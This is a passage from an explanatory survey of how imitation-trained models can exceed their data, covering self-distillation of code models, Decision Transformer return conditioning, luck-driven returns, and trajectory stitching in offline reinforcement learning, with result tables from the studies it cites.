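This is more than the low-temperature effect written into the weights, because the original Qwen model's score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% when the researchers tuned its temperature without training it. They explain the difference by two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, such as the name of a particular variable. At a fork, several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. A low temperature reduces errors at the locks but makes the model try the same approach every time at the forks.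 A high temperature gives variety at the forks but causes errors at the locks.

Training on truncated samples can help with both. At a lock, truncation leaves little except the right token, so the model learns to give it more probability. At a fork, several good options survive, and a high sampling temperature makes their probabilities more equal. The trained model can then run at a higher temperature with fewer errors. In one series of runs, the best result came from sampling the training data at a temperature of 2.0 from the ten most probable tokens. The researchers' measurements on Qwen fit this account. After training, less probability remained on unlikely tokens, and raising the temperature spread the model's choices over more of the likely ones. The share of hard problems that it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, which would be surprising if training had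 only made it repeat its most likely answer.

The researchers also tried deliberately bad demonstrations, sampled at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of them contained no usable code, so at most 38% can have been correct, yet training on them raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench from 42.4% to 48.1%. The training and test problems were different, so the 38% and the 48.1% are not strictly comparable, but the model clearly did not improve by copying good programs. In this case the gain also depended on using truncation when sampling from the trained model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude that code models have abilities that ordinary sampling does not bring out. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) builds on the same idea by having the model check its own samples before it learns from them.

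Other kinds of self-distillation give the model extra information, and their results are less secure. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SDPO, which trains a model to match a copy of itself that has also seen a successful solution and error messages. The original evaluation on programming problems used the same problems for training and testing. With separate problems for each, SDPO lowered three models' test scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while training on rewards raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. On the training problems, SDPO produced large gains and a narrower range of solutions, which suggests memorization. This does not refute the Apple result, which came from a different method and a separate set of test problems.

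Self-training can also work without a vote. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt software tasks and then explain what had gone right or wrong. They trained it to predict only the explanations, not the actions. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. In separate runs, they trained it on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. On two of these, it began to succeed 1.75% and 3.29% of the time. Voting is unlikely to explain those successes, because none of the 64 attempts contained a complete solution to copy. But the explanations could draw on test results, so the model was learning from feedback as well as from its own behaviour.

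## Asking the model for a higher return than the data contain

Voting among demonstrators fails where most of them choose badly. Return conditioning instead uses the logged scores, which show which runs went well. Engineers train the model to predict actions given the return that followed, and a user then asks it for a high return. This can bring out good behaviour that is rare in the data, but there is much less evidence that it can bring out behaviour better than anything in the data.

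### How the Decision Transformer works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced the best-known model of this kind. They rewrote each trajectory as

$$\tau = (\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T)$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and *R̂* the return-to-go at each step. They replaced the individual rewards with returns-to-go because the model has to choose actions that lead to future rewards, and past rewards don't tell it what the user wants.

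Suppose the charging robot reaches its fork after one move. The return-to-go there is 7 on every run that turned left and 4 on every run that turned right.

Training is ordinary imitation. The network reads the last few steps, each encoded as three tokens, and predicts each recorded action from the tokens before it. The loss is cross-entropy for button presses and squared error for continuous actions such as torques. Unlike a model trained by plain behavioral cloning, this one learns which actions tend to come after a high number and which after a low one.

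At run time the future return is unknown, so the user supplies a target, such as 6 for the robot. The robot loses a point on its first move, so the software subtracts that reward of −1 from the target, raising it to 7. The model then receives a 7 at the fork. Every recorded run with a 7 there turned left, so the robot turns left. The software keeps updating the target this way until the run ends. The model also receives the earlier targets, but *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) finds that they are redundant and that removing all but the current one improves performance.

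Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what a perfect model of this kind would do. If *β*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the demonstrators take action *a* in state *s*, and *g* is the return that the user asks for, the model's probability is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

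The fraction compares how often the return *g* follows that action with how often it follows that state overall. If the operator turned left on only 20% of the runs, the robot's probability of turning left when asked for 6 points is 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1. The robot therefore turns left every time and earns 6 points a run, which exceeds the operator's average of 3.6 but only equals the best trajectory in the data.

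### Results on recorded robot data

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs that includes the Hopper data described earlier. In the medium-replay data, the average score is 17, the best demonstrator averages about 44, and the best run scored 99. The researchers asked the model for a raw return of 3,600, about 13% more than the best run's, and it scored 82.7. That clearly beat the best demonstrator's average but not the best run.

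Most of this gain comes from selecting good runs, which does not require a return token. Chen and colleagues checked this by cloning only the runs with the highest returns. The averages below cover eight datasets from four simulated robots.

| Method | Average over eight datasets | Hopper, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 56.1 | 82.7 |
| Clone of the best 10% of the data | 56.7 | 70.6 |
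| Clone of the best 25% | 52.7 | 58.6 |
| Clone of the best 40% | 49.4 | 31.0 |
| Clone of all the data | 39.5 | 27.6 |

On average, conditioning on return did no better than cloning only the 10% of the data with the highest returns. Chen and colleagues argue that conditioning still has an advantage, because the user doesn't have to guess the right cut-off in advance. But the user of a Decision Transformer has to choose a target return instead.

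Selection can make an imitator much better than its demonstrator. In a small grid world called Key-to-Door, an agent succeeds only if it picks up a key in one room and later reaches a door in another. The demonstrator moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. Cloning only the successful runs gave a success rate of 95.1%, while cloning all the runs gave 1.6%. The data contained roughly 300 successes, and both selective methods learned to repeat them reliably.

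Conditioning does better than filtering when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues used only 500,000 recorded steps per Atari game, so the best 10% was a very small dataset. On Breakout, the Decision Transformer reached 267.5% of a professional player's score, compared with 138.9% for a clone of all the data and 28.5% for a clone of the best 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest that even poor games help the model generalize. Brandfonbrener and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, but they note that a conditional model must learn a more complicated function, which can cancel the benefit.

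### Targets above the best run

The Atari tests also included target returns far above any in the data. The scores below are percentages of a professional player's score, averaged over three training runs.

| Game | Target, relative to the best game in the data | Decision Transformer | Plain clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | about the same | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | about the same | 106.1 | 85.2 |
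| Qbert | about five times | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | about five times | 2.4 | 2.1 |

On Qbert and Seaquest, conditioning made almost no difference. The gaps in score are smaller than the spread between training runs, which was 11.4 points for the Decision Transformer on Qbert and 0.7 on Seaquest. The high targets may not have limited the scores, since Chen and colleagues had also tried one and three times the best return and settled on five. More likely, the model barely responded to targets in that range. When they raised the Qbert target from 2,500 to 14,000 in a separate experiment, the score did not change significantly.

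Chen and colleagues nevertheless claim some extrapolation. They varied the target return and plotted it against the return that the model achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost exactly on Pong and two of the simulated robots. On Seaquest, they could prompt the model with a higher return than any game in the data, and they conclude that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". If so, the effect is small. The model scored 2.4%, far less than it would have scored by achieving five times the best recorded return, and the plain clone, which had no target, scored 2.1%.

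In theory, there is no reason to expect a model to achieve a higher return than the data contain just because it is asked to. If a return never occurs in the data, the formula for the perfect model divides by zero and is undefined, and nothing in training penalizes the network for responding badly to that target. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a target far above the data as a request to extrapolate. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) notes that a good target should be large and also appear in the data, and that a preset number cannot properly meet both requirements. It also reports a simple test in which the researchers removed the best actions from the training data. The Decision Transformer struggled to find them, while methods that adjusted the action using a learned estimate of its value could choose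 actions outside the data.

Engineers still routinely set the starting target above the highest return theoretically possible, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026). This gets the best behavior the model has learned, provided that the network responds to an impossible target as it does to the highest ones in its training data.

### Letting the model choose a plausible target

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, found a way to avoid impossible targets. They trained one network with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. For each game, they used 100 million steps recorded as specialist agents progressed from beginner to expert, with no filter like Gato's.

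They put the return after the screen image in each step, so the network learned to predict the return as well as the action. At run time it looks at the screen and gives a probability to each possible return *R* from −20 to 100. The software then increases the probabilities of high returns:

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \propto P(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

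Here *R*-low is −20, *R*-high is 100, and *κ*, which sets the strength of the preference, is 10. Suppose the network gives a return of 30 a probability of 10% and a return of 60 a probability of 2%. The formula multiplies the probability of 60 relative to that of 30 by about 12, so 60 becomes 2.4 times as likely as 30. For a return of 100, the factor relative to 30 is about 340, but 100 remains very unlikely if the network gave it a probability of one in a million. The software draws a return from the adjusted probabilities, the network chooses an action to match, and the process repeats at the next step.

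The model scored 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the data. Both figures are averages over games after dropping the best and worst quarters. The model also beat a plain clone of the same size on 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model only once, but five training runs of a smaller version varied by only about 5 points, so the 25-point lead over the data is unlikely to be chance.

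They also compared the model's three best attempts out of 16 at each game with the best score in the training data. They report significant improvement "in a number of games", without stating how many. Taking the three best attempts gives the model a higher score than its average, but the training data contain far more games, and so more chances of a lucky one. This is stronger evidence than the Seaquest result that the model can exceed the best trajectory, though only in some games. The model is conditioned only on returns that are plausible under its own predictions, so the gain need not come from extrapolation and may come from joining good stretches of different games, which the next section covers.

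Lee and colleagues also tested whether the bad games were useful by retraining 40-million-parameter models on only the best 10% of the games. Plain cloning improved and the Decision Transformer got worse, but the Decision Transformer trained on all the games beat both.

### When high returns come from luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 10 with a probability of 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average. Demonstrators who choose each action half of the time average 0.75. A user who wants the best result asks for 10. Every run that returned 10 took the gamble, so the formula gives

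$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05} = 1$$

The model gambles every time and gets an average return of 0.5, which is half the return of the safe action and less than the 0.75 a plain clone would get. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model has correctly learned what the demonstrators did on the runs that returned 10. It did not learn how often the same action returned nothing.

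In this case the user could ask for a return of 1, but that does not always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that the demonstrators choose equally often. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half of the time, but its other returns are so low that it averages −2.5. The third has a random return that is never exactly 1. If the user asks for 1, the model takes the first action two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time, and averages −0.17.

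Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions.

- The return that the user asks for occurs in the data, with a probability of at least *α* from any starting state.
- The world is nearly deterministic, so in any state an action has its usual result except with a probability of at most *ε*.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

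If a task has *H* steps and each can earn at most one point, the model's average return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a deterministic world *ε* is zero, so the model achieves exactly the return the user asks for, and it plays perfectly if the data contain the best possible return. In a 50-step task where one run in ten reaches the target and one step in 100,000 goes differently from usual, the shortfall is at most 0.3 points out of 50. The guarantee is uninformative for the gamble, even though the gamble has the same result 95% of the time. Only 2.5% of the runs returned 10, so the bound on the shortfall is 2.1 on a scale where the highest possible return is 1.

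A model can outperform its demonstrators without finding the best policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which a good action wins 95% of the time and a bad one wins 5% of the time, but the demonstrators choose the good action in 5% of runs. (The figures here fill in their general formula.) The demonstrators win 9.5% of their runs. Half of those wins come from each action, so a model conditioned on winning chooses the good action half of the time and wins 50% of its runs. Always choosing the good action would win 95%.

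The requirement that the return occur in the data is the more basic limit, because it applies even when the environment has no randomness. If demonstrators choose correctly half of the time at each of 20 forks, fewer than one run in a million gets every fork right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

They tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane. It receives a reward of 1 for each moment in a central goal area and -1 for each moment in a larger ring around it. The data came from a random walk, which almost always spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so good returns were very rare. Return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. The same kind of model did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

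Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the best trajectories in the dataset". On this view, the data still limit the agent, but the limit is the return of the best trajectory, which is higher than the average return that limits a plain clone.

The favourable results above come from tasks that suit the method. Paster and colleagues note that the simulated robots and Atari games in the standard tests are deterministic or nearly so, and that an agent can do well in them by replaying a promising sequence of actions. Lee and colleagues also switched off sticky actions, an option that makes a game randomly repeat the previous button press. Conversations, driving and other tasks that involve other people are much less predictable.

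### Conditioning on what the agent controls

One fix is to change the label. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about how the environment behaved. A return of 10 does not meet this condition, because a run reaches it only when the gamble pays off.

The ESPER method sorts the trajectories into groups. Training favors groupings that reflect the agent's actions and penalizes those that help a second network predict the environment's responses. ESPER then labels each trajectory with the average return of its group and trains the policy on those labels. In the gamble example, all trajectories with the safe action get a label of 1, and all those with the gamble get 0.5, whether it won or lost. Asking for the highest label, 1, now selects the safe action.

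Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning on three tasks that involve chance, scored so that 1.0 is the best possible average. On a gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0 and return conditioning scored −0.02. ESPER scored 0.99 against 0.80 at Connect Four with a partly random opponent, and 0.81 against 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048. ESPER's highest target is also lower, because it is the best average among the groups rather than the return of the luckiest run.

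Another option is to condition on advantage, the difference between an action's expected return and the average for that state. In the gamble example, the state's average is 0.75, so the safe action has an advantage of +0.25 and the gamble −0.25. Asking for a positive advantage selects the safe action. *ACT* (2023) conditions on advantage instead of return-to-go, which it criticizes for "blind optimism" about random events. But logs do not record advantages, so a separate network has to estimate them, and its errors produce wrong labels.

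Robotics researchers now use this idea widely, usually with just two labels, as in the robot model π*0.6, which a later section covers. *ROVE* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots. A learned critic estimates the advantage of each short sequence of actions, and the top 30% get a positive label and the rest a negative one. The model trains on all the sequences, with the label added to its text instruction, and the researchers then prompt it with the positive label.

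A model's actions can also fail to depend on the label. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) compares the training signals that a policy gets from true and random advantages. Averaged over 20 simulated tasks, the two signals were nearly identical, so the policy was in effect learning plain imitation. Unlike the problem of luck, this one would remain even with perfect labels. It may be related to the weak response to high targets on Qbert and Seaquest, though nobody has shown a connection.

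Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tried to improve both the accuracy of the labels and the model's response to them. They trained real robot arms to stack bowls and to hang a key on a hook, using 100 clean demonstrations and 100 that deliberately included mistakes and retries for each task. Earlier methods scored the robot's progress at two moments and set the label by whether the difference passed a cut-off, so a small error in either score could flip the label. Wang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the label directly from both moments. They also fed the label into every layer of the part of the model that produces actions, whereas earlier methods put it in the text prompt. They ran each version 30 times per task.

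| Training method | Bowls stacked | Key hung |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone, clean demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Plain clone, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Best earlier labelling method | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Direct labels in the text prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct labels in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Better labels and a stronger response to them both seem to have helped, although Wang and colleagues caution that 30 trials per version are too few to establish that each contributes independently. The results do not show a robot exceeding its demonstrators. Every training run ended in success, including those with retries, so even a 90% success rate is below that of the training data. Conditioning helped the robot imitate the useful parts of messy data, which recovered some of the performance that a plain clone loses.

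### Asking a language model for better work

The same method works with text. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) sorts the returns into bands and trains the model with a separate token for each band. At test time the model always receives the token for the top band. As in games, a theoretical drawback is that the data must contain examples with high returns.

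A quality prompt does something similar without special tokens. The user asks for the work of an expert, and the model relies on whatever signs of expertise appeared in its training text. The best-known argument that prompting this way could produce better-than-human performance came from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever granted that this looks true on the surface, but argued that one could ask a capable enough model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Such a person may not exist, but the model might still work out how they would behave.

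Patel asked where the model would get that insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. To predict their words well, a model has to understand what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. It could then combine traits that no real person has together and predict what such a person would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

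The strength of the argument depends on how much the user asks for. Asking for the work of the best people in the data is like asking a Decision Transformer for a return that some runs achieved. Evidence from games and simulated robots suggests that this can make a model perform well above the average of its data, as long as the text contains reliable signs of quality.

Some evidence also supports asking for a combination of real people's abilities. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on simulated experts, and it pooled what the experts knew. It did not need a special prompt to do this, but its knowledge matched that of an imaginary person who had read everything the experts wrote.

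Sutskever also had in mind a person "with far greater mental ability than the rest of us", and no text by such a person exists. Asking a model to imitate that person resembles setting the targets on Qbert and Seaquest, where the model did about as well as a plain clone. Those results don't settle the question, because they come from small networks that each learned a single game, while Sutskever assumes a very capable model.

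The label may also not mean what the user intends. Much of the writing about geniuses is by ordinary people, so a model that predicts it well may produce what ordinary people imagine a genius would say. Similarly, some investors described as great took bad risks and got lucky, and a model that imitates them may learn to take the same risks.

Sutskever has since put more weight on the limits of current models. One chapter of his second interview with Patel is titled "Why humans generalize better than models". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. This does not contradict his earlier argument, but that argument relies on models generalizing well beyond their examples.

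Researchers could test this directly in chess by training a network on games labelled with the players' ratings, none above 1500, and then asking it to play like someone rated 2000. If the network played better when asked for 2000 than when asked for 1500, and better than any low-temperature clone trained on the same games, it would have extrapolated in the way Sutskever describes. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test with ChessFormer, because their networks were trained without the ratings.

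## Joining the best parts of different trajectories

The best complete run in the data limits what return conditioning can achieve, but the parts of a better course of action may be spread across several runs. Suppose a dataset holds 200 runs on a small map. In 100 of them, the demonstrator goes from A through B to a dead end. In the other 100, the demonstrator goes from C through B to the goal, which earns one point. No run goes from A to the goal, although the data contain both halves of that route. Stitching means joining such parts into a course of action that no single run contains.

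A plain clone that sees only its current position stitches here by accident. Half the runs through B turned towards the goal, so the clone reaches the goal half the time from either start. Its average still equals the data average, because its gain from A equals its loss from C. A clone that reads its whole history does not stitch, because every run from A in the data ended at the dead end.

### How value learning finds the route

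Offline reinforcement learning, which learns to maximize return from a fixed dataset without new interaction, usually works by estimating the value of each action. This is the return that an agent can expect if it takes the action and then acts as well as possible. Q-learning, the classic method, goes through the recorded steps again and again and updates each estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

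Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *s′* is the next state. All the estimates start at zero. After one pass over the data, turning towards the goal at B has a value of 1, and turning towards the dead end has a value of 0. On the next pass, moving from A to B gets a value of 0 + max(1, 0) = 1, although no run from A ever reached the goal. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action now goes from A to B to the goal. Each update uses a single step, so it doesn't matter which run the step came from.

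Taking the maximum causes problems when a neural network estimates the values. The network also assigns values to actions that no demonstrator took, and if one of those values is too high, the maximum selects it and the update passes the error back to earlier states. An agent that cannot act in the world cannot correct the error by trying the action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) addresses this by pushing its estimates below the true values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from actions in the data.

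Value learning can therefore exceed the best trajectory in its data, but it is not imitation, so this does not refute the claim that imitation is limited to the demonstrator's level. Return conditioning is closer to imitation, so it matters more whether that method can join parts of different trajectories.

### Why asking for a high return need not find it

*ACT* points out that a return-to-go describes only the run it came from. On the map, every run from A has a return-to-go of 0, both at A and at B. If the user asks for 1 at A, the model has no example to follow. If the user asks for 0, the model goes to B, where its target is still 0 because it has earned nothing on the way, so it copies the runs that went to the dead end.

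Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse a similar map, where the demonstrators who start at A head for B only half the time. Even with unlimited data, a return-conditioned model reaches the goal on at most half its runs, and only if the user asks for a return of 0 at A and switches to 1 at B. With the usual rule, which only subtracts the rewards received from the requested return, the model never reaches the goal.

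The multi-game Decision Transformer of Lee and colleagues comes close to making this switch, because it predicts a new plausible high return at every step. That might explain how it beat the best recorded score in some Atari games. At A, however, every plausible return is 0, so it would still imitate the demonstrators' usual choice.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give an even smaller example in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. An agent takes two steps, picking 0 or 1 at each and receiving that many points, so the best return is 2. The data contain two runs.

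| | First pick | Return-to-go | Second pick | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every possible pick occurs at every step, so the data contain everything value learning needs. Picking 1 at the second step has a value of 1, so picking 1 at the first step has a value of 1 + 1 = 2. A Decision Transformer, however, is trained with a return-to-go of 1 before both first picks, so it learns to pick 0 and 1 equally often there. When the user asks for 2, a target that never occurs in training, Zhou and colleagues assume that the model blends its responses to the targets it was trained on. The first step has only one such target, so the model still picks 0 half of the time, and after picking 0 it cannot reach a return of 2.

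The assumption is reasonable here, because a single target gives the network no trend to extend. But the proof does not show that these models cannot stitch, as is often claimed. If the model picks 1 first, its target falls to 1, and a model that sees only the current step and target then picks 1 again and earns 2 in total. It would find the best actions by luck about half the time.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that returns-to-go can fail to show which step earned the reward. Suppose two games each last two moves, and each move is left or right. In the first game, right scores a point on the first move and left scores one on the second. In the second game, left scores a point on both moves. The data for the first game come from one player who always goes left and another who always goes right. In the second game, one player goes left then right, and the other goes right then left. Every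 run earns 1 point, and the two games produce identical records. On the first move, left and right each appear with a return-to-go of 1. On the second, left appears with 1 and right with 0. But the best first move is right in the first game and left in the second, so a model given only the current state and return-to-go must lose at least half a point on average in one of them.

### The stitch-easy and stitch-hard tests

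These proofs leave open whether real networks generalize well enough to stitch. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with their simulated point on a plane, this time giving a reward only in the goal area and using a wall to limit the routes to it. In the stitch-easy dataset, some runs begin at the start and move upwards, and others begin on the left side and move to the goal. To reach the goal from the start, the agent has to go up and then continue as the left-hand runs did.

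A simple return-conditioned network, which takes only the current state and the target as input, did almost as well as the value-learning methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely with all six targets the researchers tried. It also takes the history as input, and every training run that began at the start had continued to the top of the plane, so it did the same.

The stitch-hard dataset adds runs that go right from the start, away from the useful route, and this became the most common behaviour there. The simple network now failed too, doing no better than a clone of the runs with the highest returns. Its earlier success was therefore not real stitching, because every run from the start in the easy dataset headed towards the useful route, and the network only had to copy that behaviour until it reached a state where the target return was informative. One of the two value-learning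 methods also struggled on the hard dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues blame unstable training and a term in its loss that pulls it towards copying the data.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in D4RL's ant-maze tasks, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The demonstrations are highly random, so an agent has to combine pieces of them. Value learning did far better on these tasks than cloning or return conditioning.

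### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Stitching is most useful when the data are poor. But Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) show in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that, under certain conditions, offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning even with expert data.

- **The task has few critical states.** A robot crossing a wide room can take many headings, but at a narrow doorway only a few will do. A clone has to learn the expert's exact choices everywhere. Rewards reveal that most choices in the open room are good enough, so the learner needs precision only at the doorway.
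- **The agent starts from different places than the expert did.** The expert's data then cover some of the necessary states only thinly.
- **The data include mistakes.** A noisy expert strays from the route and comes back, which shows the learner what to avoid and how to recover.

If none of these conditions holds and the expert is perfect, Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can improve on cloning in the worst case. In states that the data do not cover, cloning and other offline methods can only guess.

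They also assume that a run's total return stays bounded however long the task is, as when an agent either succeeds or fails. For a fixed number of recorded steps, the guaranteed shortfall of cloning then grows in proportion to the length of the task. With suitably noisy data, the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning grows only with the square root of that length. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that the shortfall of cloning need not grow with task length, because they counted whole demonstrations, and a fixed number of steps contains fewer of those when each one is longer.

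The largest gains came on simulated robot-arm tasks with a scripted expert. The table gives success rates for equal amounts of data.

| Task | Clone, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, grasp an object | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object, open a drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

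CQL's lead over the clone also grew when the data had more varied starting points. In a medium-sized ant maze, CQL scored 55.9% to the clone's 53.2% on ordinary expert data, and 67.0% to 55.2% with more varied starts. But CQL's gains depended on careful tuning. Without tuning, it beat the clone on only one of 11 expert datasets. After Kumar and colleagues tuned it using only the recorded data, it scored higher on eight, though several of those leads were smaller than the spread between training runs. Because these results compare two learners, they show that offline reinforcement learning can lose less of an expert's skill than a clone does, but not that it surpasses the expert.

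*When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on a wider range of data. The first two rows below show average D4RL scores for simulated walking and running robots, and the rest show success rates for a simulated robot arm.

| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
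| Same runs, total reward given at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, recorded from learning programs | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, one skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robot arm, the least skilled of several people | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

Bhargava and colleagues found that CQL outperformed the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning only when rewards arrived at every step. Moving the same total reward to the end of each run halved CQL's score, probably because it then had to pass the value back through many more steps, with errors at each one. The Decision Transformer receives the return-to-go directly, and its score hardly changed. Cloning did best on human demonstrations, even those of the weakest operators, but it suffered most when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of random behaviour. CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of the data, while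 the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. CQL also coped best when the data were poor and the researchers added strong random noise to the agent's actions.

The ability to stitch does not guarantee that value learning will do better. Zhou and colleagues identify one reason, which is that the network has to represent every intermediate estimate the updates produce as well as the final values, and making the network larger does not guarantee that it can. They built a family of tasks in which a Q-network must grow with the number of states to meet this requirement, while 16 hidden units are always enough for a return-conditioned network. In a simulated maze where the data already contained the best route, their return-conditioned networks averaged between 90 and 113 points at each of five sizes, while CQL averaged between 12 and 38.

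### Repairs for return-conditioned models

Researchers have tried to add stitching to return conditioning in several ways. The most direct is to learn values first and use them to relabel the data. On the map, a value estimate would raise the label on the A-to-B step from 0 to 1, and a model conditioned on a return of 1 at A would then have a matching example in its training data. The Q-learning Decision Transformer relabels with value estimates from CQL, and *ACT* uses advantages.

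A second repair leaves the labels unchanged and changes how much history the model reads. In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) train a network to estimate the highest return in the data for each length of history. Suppose an agent has gone from A to B. In the data, runs that went through A and then B never earned more than 0, while runs that went through B earned up to 1. The agent therefore drops A from its history and heads for the goal. If its run so far has been good, it keeps the longer history.

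The scores below, all reported by Wu and colleagues, are averages over six D4RL datasets, with the Hopper medium-replay data shown separately.

| Method | Six datasets | Hopper, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 52.5 | 61.9 |
| Returns relabelled with values | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Clone of data with artificially joined runs | 56.3 | 50.2 |
| Adjustable history | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| IQL (value learning) | 66.7 | 92.1 |

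Relabelling made the model worse on these tasks, perhaps because it also brings in errors from the value estimates. Adjustable history helped, raising the score on the Hopper data to 89.0 from 67.6 with a fixed history of 20 steps. The 89.0 is far above the best demonstrator's average of about 44 but below the best run's 99, so it does not prove that the model joined different runs. The gain over the ordinary Decision Transformer is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues reported 82.7 for it on the same data, not 61.9. Wu and colleagues found that their model chose short histories more often on the "medium" datasets, where the gain was small, than on the medium-replay ones. They conclude that stitching happens less often on the medium-replay data but helps substantially there, and that the model avoids being misled by that data's poor runs.

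A third repair, which uses a learned model of the environment, provides stronger evidence that an agent can exceed the best trajectory. Zhou and colleagues train one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the demonstrators. The imitator then acts inside the simulation, where it sometimes switches by chance from one recorded run to another. They keep only the simulated runs whose predicted return is higher than any in the data, and train a return-conditioned policy on those. This method is close to the planning by simulation on Branwen's 2022 list, and it does not use value learning.

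They tested it in a maze where half of the recorded runs reach the goal by a detour and the other half start on a shorter route but stop partway. The recorded runs averaged 40.7 points, and the best earned 71.8. The new policy averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for the Decision Transformer and 54.0 for a policy cloned from the best 10% of runs. Four offline reinforcement-learning methods averaged between 26.4 and 77.9, with large differences between training runs.

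In three robot-arm tasks, some recorded runs carry out only the first phase and others only the second, so no run completes the task. The "joined phases" column gives the product of the two phases' approximate success rates in the data, which is the success rate a perfect imitator of both phases would achieve.

| Task | Joined phases | Plain clone | Simulated runs | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
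| Pick up an object, put it in a tray | 36% | 7% | 48% | 22% | 0% |
| Open a drawer, grasp the object | 42% | 38% | 51% | 11% | 0% |
| Close a blocking drawer, open another, grasp | 54% | 61% | 68% | 34% | 0% |

The plain clone completed two of the tasks about as often as the data would allow, although it had never seen either done from start to finish. The first kind of run ends where the second begins, so copying whatever the demonstrators did in the current state was enough. This is again the easy kind of stitching, which needs no rewards. Selecting the best simulated runs raised the success rate further. The method is fragile, however. When Zhou and colleagues replaced either the simulator or the imitator with a simpler network, the policy never succeeded at the first task. They also leave open how to make the method work in highly random environments.

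### Whether larger networks stitch without value learning

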